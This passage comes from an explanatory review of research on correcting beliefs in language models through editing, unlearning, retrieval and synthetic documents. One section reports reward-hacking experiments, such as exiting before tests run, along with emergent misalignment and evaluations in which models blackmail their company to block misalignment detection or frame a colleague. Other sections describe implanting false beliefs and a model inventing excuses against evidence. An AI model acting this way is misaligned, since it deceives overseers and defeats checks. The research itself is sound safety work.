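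Distillation reduced general ability, though. Llama 3's average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with distillation and to 31.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers filled half of each distillation batch with general instructions and trained the model to keep its original answers to them, the average was 37.2%. This lowered scores on the questions about the documents by little more than one percentage point at most.

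For corrections, overexposure would matter most if the trained date later turned out to be wrong too, because a developer would then want the model to follow a newer correction in its prompt. Park and colleagues tested only cases where the same news appeared in training and in the prompt, so their results don't show whether a model trained on one correction would follow a newer one.

### What happens when the model already believes something else?

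Most of these experiments taught models new information that didn't contradict their earlier training. Some of Park and colleagues' news did contradict it, such as the item about a new fastest man in the world, but it reported a change in the world rather than correcting a mistake.

The closest test is a smaller experiment by Padmanabhan and colleagues, who gave GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) 150 false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome". The scores are percentages, and the last column measures whether the model kept facts that should not have changed.

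| Method | New claim | New claim, reworded | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 |
| Context distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 |

Distillation replaced fewer beliefs than fine-tuning and did less damage to other facts, though the damage was still large. It had done almost no such damage on new subjects, so overwriting a fact the model has learned seems harder than adding one. Distillation may have scored lower on the new claim because GPT2-XL's predictions did not fully follow the false statements in its prompt, and the student copied those predictions. Such resistance would be useful against a false statement about the Eiffel Tower, but it would also weaken a true correction.

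Another limitation of the experiment is that its training text only asserts the new claim, whereas a correction also rejects the old one. Before training on a real correction, a developer could at least check the teacher by putting the correction in its prompt and asking it the questions planned for training, including some that mention the old date. Distillation would pass any wrong answers on to the student.

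## Does a reframing that works in the prompt also work when it is trained in?

In the one experiment that compared the two directly, a reframing that worked in the prompt did not work when it was trained in. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, to cheat on programming tasks. This made the model misbehave more in other situations, unless its prompt during that training described the cheating as acceptable. Teaching the model a similar view beforehand through synthetic documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior, even though the model appeared to hold the view on every test of belief.

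Unlike a new date for a bridge, this correction leaves the facts about cheating alone and changes what cheating implies about the model that does it. The experiment is also a harder test of belief than asking the model questions, because it measures whether the belief affects what the model learns later.

### How narrow training spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a training task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a program can call `sys.exit(0)` to end before any test runs and report success.

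Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, in which a developer fine-tunes GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then sometimes praises Nazis or gives dangerous medical advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect is broad but varies between questions.

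Harmless training data can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it with statements of odd taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats such data as evidence of bad intent and shifts away from its usual helpful character. If so, a developer might prevent the shift by giving the model another explanation for the behaviour.

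Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it afterwards. In the simplest case, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

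The method also worked on insecure code. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. A similar prompt that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such benefit.

### Training Llama to cheat

Jose and Stastny used 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt described two possible hacks, which were exiting early and writing the expected outputs directly into the code. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. As a control, they trained other copies on a version with the flaws fixed.

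Jose and Stastny base their setup on an earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). They report that this study also found that when the prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, models could learn to hack without becoming broadly misaligned.

The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from conversations that an automated auditor stages and another model grades. The ninth tests whether the model uses blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. The tenth tests whether it frames a colleague for a legal violation so that the firm expands its use of AI traders.

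Models that learned to hack without any protection scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models given either of two inoculation prompts still learned to hack but scored about the same as models that never learned to. One prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The other asked it to hack whenever it could, said this would help the developers test their environments, and called hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

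This result may not hold for every model. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in a similar experiment.

### Teaching the view beforehand

For the other route, Jose and Stastny used synthetic document fine-tuning, training on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) and an equal number of ordinary web documents. The synthetic documents describe a world where developers value reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One of them, written as a magazine article from 2035, compares a reward-hacking AI to an auditor who looks for fraud.

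The researchers then ran eleven tests of belief, most adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The trained model expressed the new view more often than the original model on all eleven, including after a four-turn debate. It also gave higher ratings to actual hacks from the reinforcement learning runs, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's.

But after it learned to hack, this model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, all worse than any of the five runs of the unprotected original. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division gives a difference this large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

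Some of the difference existed before the model learned to hack. The documents alone raised its rate of misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds about 0.09 to an average of ten measures. The researchers aren't sure why. These are the scores without that scenario:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
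| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to hack therefore raised the score about four times as much in the model trained on the documents. When that model trained on the fixed problems instead, its score reached only 0.334, so most of the increase came from hacking.

The table is stronger evidence that the documents failed than that the prompt worked. Without the blackmail scenario, hacking barely raised the original model's score, so there was little for an inoculation prompt to prevent.

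### What else differed?

The model and the programming tasks were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. Training on the documents also did not stop inoculation prompts from working, although the prompt about passing the grading script was unreliable.

The two framings did differ in content, though:

| | Inoculation prompt | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| When the model reads it | In every hacking attempt during training | Before it learns to hack |
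| What it approves of | Hacking in this task | Finding loopholes, often so that developers can fix them |
| At test time | Absent | Its effects remain in the weights |

The 2035 article praises systems that find loopholes and report them rather than exploit them silently. Writing a program that quits before the tests run, without reporting it, is silent exploitation, so a model could accept everything in the article and still regard its own hacks as the bad kind. The model's higher ratings of those hacks count against this explanation, but they show only that it approved of them more than the original model did. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. They also used a low-rank adapter, and full training or far more text might produce a stronger effect.

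They suggest this is because synthetic documents can create a new association but can't easily override an old one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour that the model presumably learned in pretraining. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to hack had no clear effect on the original model's ethical reasoning, but it made a model first trained on these documents appeal to consequences noticeably more on a set of ethical questions. Li, Wichers and colleagues had similarly used documents to link unrelated preferences, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values.

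The control shows that a belief learned from documents can influence later learning. It doesn't show that the age of the association explains the failure, because one experiment had to add a single tendency while the other had to prevent many. A closer comparison would teach a model the link between hacking and ethics, then try to remove it with a second set of documents.

Jose and Stastny also suggest that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment. The 2035 article says hacking is "not" a symptom of misalignment, but it still mentions the two together. Zhang, Li and Wu's experiments give this explanation some support, since models trained on plain statements learned mostly which words go together. But nobody has tested whether that caused the failure here.

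### How a prompt changes what training teaches

An inoculation prompt seems to work through contextual shadowing, which was a nuisance for Park and colleagues but is the purpose here. The prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so the model learns less of it. A formula in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much of the behaviour the prompt accounts for:

A = log p(answer | question, inoculation prompt) − log p(answer | question, ordinary prompt)

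Suppose the training signal favours giving a hacked answer a probability of 0.9. The model initially gives it 0.01 with an ordinary prompt and 0.5 with the inoculation prompt. Training has to raise the log probability by ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, with the ordinary prompt, but only by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.6, with the inoculation prompt. A is the difference between these two amounts, about 3.9.

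Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on malicious answers. Prompts asking for an evil character lowered the model's initial loss on these answers from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token, but neutral prompts did not. After training, a judge model rated how evil the model's own answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was about 92 after unprotected training and 32 after training with the evil prompts. Training with neutral prompts gave 95% of the unprotected score.

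An intervention can also block a trait without lowering the loss. Grant and colleagues also added a vector for "evil" to the model's activations during training. This protected the model about as well as the prompts did, with a score of 33, but raised the loss to 3.97.

The researchers also examined the part of the gradient that pushes the activations towards "evil". The prompts reduced this push almost to zero, but they must also change something else that matters. When the researchers removed that part of the gradient without using a prompt, the model still became almost as evil as before. When they removed it with the prompts in place, the protection remained.

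A belief installed beforehand works differently because the model still has it after training. The formula no longer has one prompt that explains the behaviour and another that doesn't, so A is zero. The documents may make hacking more likely from the start, which leaves less to learn, but that tendency remains at test time. Jose and Stastny's model did learn to hack faster after training on the documents. This account explains why expecting a behaviour isn't enough to stop its effects from spreading, but not why the documents made those effects worse.

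### Giving the belief a cue

If the missing contrast matters, a trained-in association should work better when a cue triggers it during training and is absent later. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. They taught a Qwen model that "You are Bob" means answering in Spanish and "You are Alice" means answering in capital letters. Then they trained it on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Putting "You are Bob" in the prompt during this training protected the model against learning Spanish about as well as directly stating that it speaks Spanish. "You are Alice" protected it less well against learning to use capitals.

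O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this on a larger scale with NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Super. They invented a new token to name a special mode. About 300 million tokens of synthetic documents explained that AI systems may behave unsafely in this mode but well outside it. In one document, an assistant in this mode tells someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to wait a few days, and a note explains that the assistant would normally recommend emergency care.

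After ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt saying that the model was in the special mode. They then tested it without the token. It gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but no documents. On the wider tests, its average misalignment rate was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model.

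A reframing stored in the weights can limit how far the effects of later training spread. The documents' content explains only part of the benefit, because documents about a mode in which the model relates everything to baking also reduced misalignment, though usually by less. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented more of the risky advice and did about as well on the wider tests.

The method's results also depended on its settings. It did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion weights, and results were mixed in one with 550 billion. Training on 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million made the results worse. But in a reinforcement learning task that rewarded only harmful advice, the broadest set of documents protected the model in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

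These results suggest that Jose and Stastny's attempt may have failed because their documents lacked a cue. But O'Brien and colleagues also used a different model, trained all its weights, and added the documents before chat training, so the cue may not explain the difference. A direct test would add a cue to Jose and Stastny's documents and compare hacking runs with and without it.

### Protection that depends on the prompt

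The same contrast can leave a model that still behaves badly when given similar prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues told their trained model that it was "in quarantine mode", without using the special token, it gave risky advice 51% of the time, about as often as with no documents. Before the risky-advice training, the same words had produced no risky advice.

After inoculation, even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary conversations. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a particular format from the training data. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this when the model was tested without a system prompt. Restoring the inoculation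 prompt brought the rate close to 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the Hitler persona at substantial rates, though results varied a lot between runs.

Training on a model's own answers may reduce this problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction to answer falsely as the inoculation prompt. When they restored that prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if it had been trained on its own answers, and 22% if it had been trained on another model's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment when the prompt was an instruction to answer *correctly*. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, so the prompt in Jose and Stastny's experiment may leave less hidden misbehaviour than the Hitler example suggests.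 A developer would still need to test the model with prompts that resemble the training prompt, including ones with the opposite instruction.

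## How can a wrong belief be corrected after training?

The most dependable method so far is to leave the model's weights unchanged and have a search system add the correction to the prompt whenever a question calls for it. Even then, the small models in the main experiment missed more than half of a correction's implications. Changing the weights means the correction doesn't have to be in the prompt, but the existing methods have drawbacks. Editing often damages other knowledge, unlearning mostly suppresses the answers to particular questions, and training on synthetic documents can make a model treat invented things as real.

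### Do models know which papers journals have retracted?

When a journal finds serious problems in an article, it can retract the article and publish a notice explaining why. These notices are real corrections, and models have presumably been trained on some of them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. All of the articles had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract of each article, without web access, and asked whether the article had been retracted.

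OpenAI's GPT OSS denied that the article had been retracted in 82% of cases, Google's Gemma 3 in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%. All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, whereas chance would produce an overlap of about 0.5 articles. They had therefore learned something about those cases, perhaps because the press covered them widely, but their explanations were usually wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, the paper misreported where its materials came from and how the researchers had measured and processed the data.

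As a control, Thelwall asked about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. The models falsely reported a retraction 55 times with the full text and 28 times with only the title and abstract. Nearly half of the full-text answers were missing or in the wrong format, but the error rate among the usable ones was 0.11%. The models recognised 12% to 18% of real retractions, far more than that error rate would explain, so their answers reflect some knowledge.

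A model may fail to identify an article as retracted because its training data included the article and many texts citing it, but not the retraction notice, or included the notice too rarely for the model to learn it. Thelwall thinks the training data probably included news of such prominent retractions several times, but he could not count how often. The model may also have stored the retraction but fail to retrieve it when given only a title and abstract. The failure therefore doesn't show that models learn claims from training but not their corrections.

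Another problem is that the question included the instruction to answer "from its title and abstract", and many models replied that the supplied text did not mention a retraction. A model that had learned about the retraction could have given the same reply by following the instruction literally. A better test would drop that phrase and compare each answer with the number of times the retraction appears in the training data. This comparison is possible for models with public training data, such as OLMo.

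The control also happened to include a small test of corrections in the prompt. Three of its articles had been retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine cases. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits other evidence that models use a correction more reliably when it is in the prompt.

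These models can't make up for a missing notice by judging the article themselves. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the control articles, Gemma reported some in at least 97% of those from each journal.

### Looking up the correction

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) mentions "Bixonimania", a fabricated disease that models have described as real. Correcting this belief is a demanding test because there is no true cause or treatment to replace the false ones. The model has to conclude that no drug treats the disease and that nobody has it. None of the experiments below used Bixonimania, so it serves here only to illustrate how each remedy would apply.

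A developer could start by keeping a list of corrections outside the model. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, tested a simple system of this kind, which they call selective contextual reasoning. It handles each question in three steps:

1. A retriever, which is a small model that turns texts into vectors, finds the stored sentences closest to the question.
2. The language model picks the sentence that best matches what the question asks, or replies that none is relevant.
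3. If it picked a sentence, the model answers with that sentence in its prompt. Otherwise it answers without help.

The second step is there because similar wording doesn't guarantee relevance. If the list says that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria (one of the test's invented facts), a question about his mother looks very similar to that sentence but has nothing to do with it.

He and colleagues compared this system with ten methods that change the model or its internal vectors. The table shows some of the results, as percentages, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights after it had received every invented change in a test set of 839 entries, one at a time.

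| Method | New fact | Reworded question | Other facts kept | Implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 7.9 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| Selective contextual reasoning | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

ROME rewrites a matrix in one layer, and AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect other knowledge. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores a replacement vector for each edited question. GRACE almost always gave the new fact when the question had its original wording but almost never when the question was reworded, so a test that used only the original wording would make GRACE look like the best method.

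The comparison puts the editing methods at a disadvantage. ROME was not designed for hundreds of edits in a row, and its changes to the weights accumulate until the model stops working. On Llama 2, its average over the four measures was about 45% after ten edits but zero after a hundred. A developer with a single correction would therefore get much better results from editing than those in the table.

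With selective contextual reasoning, models answered only 26% to 49% of questions about an edit's implications correctly, depending on the model and dataset, even though the edited fact was in the prompt. If an edit makes DiCaprio Syrian, for instance, the model should infer that his country's currency is the Syrian pound. Some of the failures may come from the test. The models had to answer "without any explanation", so they could not write out the intermediate step. They were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. One published example gives "USA" as the right answer to a question that spells the name "Di Caprio", although the edit made him Syrian. Unless that is a misprint, the benchmark sometimes marks a correct answer as wrong.

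For the invented disease, the developer would store a sentence such as "Bixonimania is a fabricated disease, and nobody has ever had it." If a user asks how to treat Bixonimania, the search will probably find this sentence because the question contains the same name. But if a user describes symptoms without naming a disease, the model might be the first to mention Bixonimania. The search would have had little to match, because it ran before the model wrote the name. A system could reduce this risk by also searching for corrections that match its draft answer.

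The stored sentence lasts as long as the list does, and a developer can change it in seconds. But the false belief is still in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the list gets the old answers.

### Editing the weights and its side effects

To correct the model itself, a developer could edit a few of its weights. An edit treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and replaces the object. For example, it might change "Bixonimania is a disease" to "Bixonimania is a hoax".

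Changing one fact usually requires changing others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods of the time often failed to make such changes, and putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

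*RIPPLECOT* (2024), which presents a method that adds worked reasoning to the prompt, reports that questions that needed two steps were the hardest. Performance generally fell further as the number of steps increased.

Newer tests show that the problem remains. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures ripples in both directions:

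positive ripple rate = related facts that changed correctly / related facts that should change

negative ripple rate = facts that were right and are now wrong / facts that should stay the same

Typical editing methods averaged a positive rate of 62.5% and a negative rate of 64.7% on RippleEdits. For Bixonimania, this would mean that the model drops about six in ten of its false beliefs, such as those about treatment and symptoms, but also loses about six in ten of the nearby facts it should have kept. For instance, it might start calling a real disease a hoax.

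Methods differ widely around this average. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes its own editing method, tested 100 edits about well-known subjects, one at a time. On RippleEdits' preservation test, AlphaEdit scored a perfect 1.000, while MEMIT, an older method that spreads an edit over several layers, scored 0.074. But AlphaEdit scored only 0.210 on logical consequences of the new fact, and all three methods tested scored 0.000 on one of the two kinds of two-step question. The zeros may partly reflect a small number of such questions, but they give no reason to expect an edit to extend to its more distant implications.

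AlphaEdit's perfect preservation score is also much higher than the 16.9% in He and colleagues' test. The two tests differ in several ways, but the number of edits is the most likely cause of the gap. A constraint that protects other knowledge during one edit may fail to protect it over hundreds.

An edit can also damage the model's knowledge of logically unrelated facts. *RippleBench* (2025) therefore uses Wikipedia to find topics at increasing distances from the edited one, and counts any unintended change as a ripple. For a medical correction, this would mean testing the model on similar diseases, then on medicine more broadly, then on unrelated subjects.

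### Making the model forget

If an edit is too risky, a developer might settle for removing the false claim. Unlearning methods try to do this by reversing ordinary training. One of them, gradient difference, combines two kinds of update:

θ_new = θ − η · w_r · (gradient of the loss on text to keep) + η · w_f · (gradient of the loss on text to forget)

Here w_r and w_f set the balance between keeping and forgetting. The minus sign makes the text to be kept more probable, as in normal training, and the plus sign makes the text to be forgotten less probable.

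Paul and colleagues tested whether training a model to forget answers removes the claim behind them or only the answers to the questions used for training. They took papers from Dolma, a public collection of text used to train OLMo models, and had GPT-5 extract their main claims. One of their three sets covers 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. For each claim, they wrote several kinds of question, such as true-or-false and multiple choice, and divided these into two groups. They trained the model to forget the answers to one group, then checked whether it had also forgotten the answers to the other.

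The table shows the percentage of exact matches for the retracted papers after training on the first group. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the old answers as rejected choices. Both methods here also train the model on text it should retain.

| Model and method | Trained questions | Other questions, same claims | Claims in cited papers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
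| OLMo 3, original | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo 3, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3, original | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference reduced accuracy on the questions used in training, but the models could still answer most other questions about the same claims. Forgetting therefore depended on the wording of the training text, much as learning does.

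*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found a similar contrast between editing, which often changed related facts by accident, and unlearning, which mostly failed to spread beyond its target.

The Llama model trained with NPO may not be a real exception, even though its accuracy fell on both groups of questions. It also lost 14 percentage points on MMLU. A model that knew nothing and guessed should score higher than 12.8%, because Paul and colleagues' sample questions all come with a few possible answers, even the fill-in-the-blank ones. The low score therefore suggests that the model had learned to avoid the right answers or to reply in an unusable form, rather than forgetting them.

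In another run, training OLMo on the second group lowered its exact-match score on the first group from 87.9% to 54.9%. But accuracy on claims from cited papers also fell, from 87.3% to 68.3%, so the forgetting extended beyond the target in this run too.

Even perfect unlearning would be poorly suited to correcting a model's belief in Bixonimania. It would leave the model with no information about the disease, including that it is a hoax. Because the name sounds like a medical term, the model may well treat the disease as real if a user asks about it. Unlearning makes more sense when the developer wants to remove a subject entirely, as with dangerous information, than when the model should learn that a particular claim is false.

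### Training on the true account

A developer can instead use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to train the model on many documents that give the true account. For Bixonimania, the documents might include news reports about the hoax, advice to doctors and an encyclopedia entry that calls the disease fabricated. Context distillation, with the correction in the teacher's prompt, could serve the same purpose.

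Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that SDF makes models more likely to treat other invented things as real, even things that the documents never mention. This side effect, which they call reality drift, is a particular problem when the goal is to correct a wrong belief. They measure it by asking the model whether something is real or fictional, starting its answer with "It is", and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. After SDF on documents about an unrelated behaviour, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 1% before.

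Sutradhar and Roger used the same method to test 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one false fact. They compared 24 real things with 24 invented ones of the same kind, such as the mineral olivine with "orrenite". They measured separation as the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
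| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The whole loss came from the trained models accepting invented things as real, and they did not start to doubt real ones. For famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, probably because the models had learned in pretraining that these things are fictional. The damage would be easy to miss, since the models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

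A developer who trained a model to reject Bixonimania might therefore make it more likely to believe in the next invented disease. This might not happen, because the 25 models learned false facts from documents full of made-up supporting detail. Documents about a real hoax could cite real people and institutions, and they would state that something is invented, which none of the false accounts needed to do, so they might cause less drift, or none. The developer could measure this by asking the model about other invented diseases before and after training.

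Putting a short tag in front of every training document, as Slocum and colleagues did, reduces the drift. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B gave made-up things an average 59% probability of being real after ordinary SDF and 28% with a tag. But the tag also weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach, by about 13 points out of 100.

### Changing the pretraining data

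The drift seems to depend on when the model sees the documents. Developers usually apply SDF after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF interferes with what the model learned in those stages. Developers could instead include the documents in pretraining or in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training.

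They tested this by mid-training Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI system that cares about animal welfare, then post-training it on 200,000 examples. The model believed in the invented things the documents described, but was only 5 percentage points more likely than a control to believe in other made-up things. This suggests that the documents don't inevitably cause the drift.

This route is very expensive for a single correction because the developer has to repeat the post-training each time the documents change. Removing false documents from the pretraining data would cost even more because it means training a new model. It would also leave the same gap as unlearning unless the developer added documents explaining the error. For Bixonimania, the practical time to make such changes is when the company is building its next model anyway.

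Post-training may also undo some of the benefit. Nutter and colleagues examined versions of NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron model that other researchers had mid-trained on documents about good values. Before post-training, the documents had reduced blackmail in a test scenario from 19% to 0%. After the first stage of post-training, the rate was 31.5%, compared with 37% for a model not trained on the documents. The experiment tested behaviour, so it doesn't show that a corrected fact would fade in the same way, but developers should recheck the correction after every stage.

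Nutter and colleagues propose a cheaper approximation, which they call grafting. They train a low-rank adapter on the pretrained model, before any post-training, and then add the resulting change to the finished model:

θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

Here θ_base stands for the pretrained weights, θ_post for the finished model's weights and Δ for the change learned from the documents. The right-hand side expresses the grafted model as the pretrained model plus the effects of the documents and of post-training, each learned separately. This works only if the two changes don't depend much on each other.

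The experiment tested grafting with five false claims in Qwen3-14B. All scores in the table are out of 100. The third row shows ordinary SDF at an earlier point in training, when the model's belief was about as strong as the grafted model's. The last column measures how decisively the model prefers one item to another when it compares pairs from a list of 500 items.

| Model | Belief in the claims | Capability | Real–invented separation | Decisiveness |
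|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the finished model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, earlier in training | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting implanted the claims somewhat less strongly than full SDF but did far less damage. The weaker belief doesn't by itself explain the smaller damage, because ordinary SDF still did much more damage at nearly the same strength of belief (third row).

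A graft can also work on more than one version of the model. In tests on OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights, one adapter trained before post-training worked on every later version. On the final chat model, it reduced the separation between real and made-up things only from 72.1 to 69.5, while adapters trained on later versions reduced it to between 41.8 and 48.7. However, the graft produced the intended behaviour less strongly. A developer could keep one adapter with the facts about Bixonimania and add it to each new release built on the same pretrained model.

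The format of the training text seems to matter. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on conversations containing harmful advice. The grafted models showed almost none of the broader misbehaviour that normal fine-tuning caused until the researchers multiplied the change by about 2.5 or 3. A correction written as questions and answers might therefore have little effect when grafted at normal strength, even if it works well in ordinary fine-tuning.

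Grafting also falls short of real mid-training. In the animal welfare experiment, the grafted model rated made-up things as 50% likely to be real on average, compared with 61% after ordinary SDF, whereas the mid-trained model showed almost no drift. All of these experiments added beliefs or behaviours. Replacing a false belief that the model already holds may be harder, because the old belief is in the pretrained weights and post-training may have reinforced it.

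### When someone disputes the correction

If a model has the correction only in its prompt, it may back down when a user replies that a doctor has diagnosed them with Bixonimania. Prompted models often backed down in Slocum and colleagues' tests, but the claims in those tests were false, so the models had good reason to give them up. A model might be more likely to keep a true correction, particularly if the prompt includes the evidence for it.

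Training can make a model defend a claim even against good evidence. Sutradhar and Roger gave a trained OLMo model the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a question pointed out that Apple's own history page gives Cupertino and 1976, the model dismissed the difference as confusion caused by a 2006 rebranding that it had made up. A model trained on a correction might explain away new evidence in the same way.

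This matters more when the correction could itself turn out to be wrong. Bixonimania is a known fabrication, so a model that firmly rejects it does little harm. But a later trial may overturn a correction about a real drug. If that happens, a developer can immediately replace a sentence in a list, but would have to retrain the model to remove a belief from its weights.
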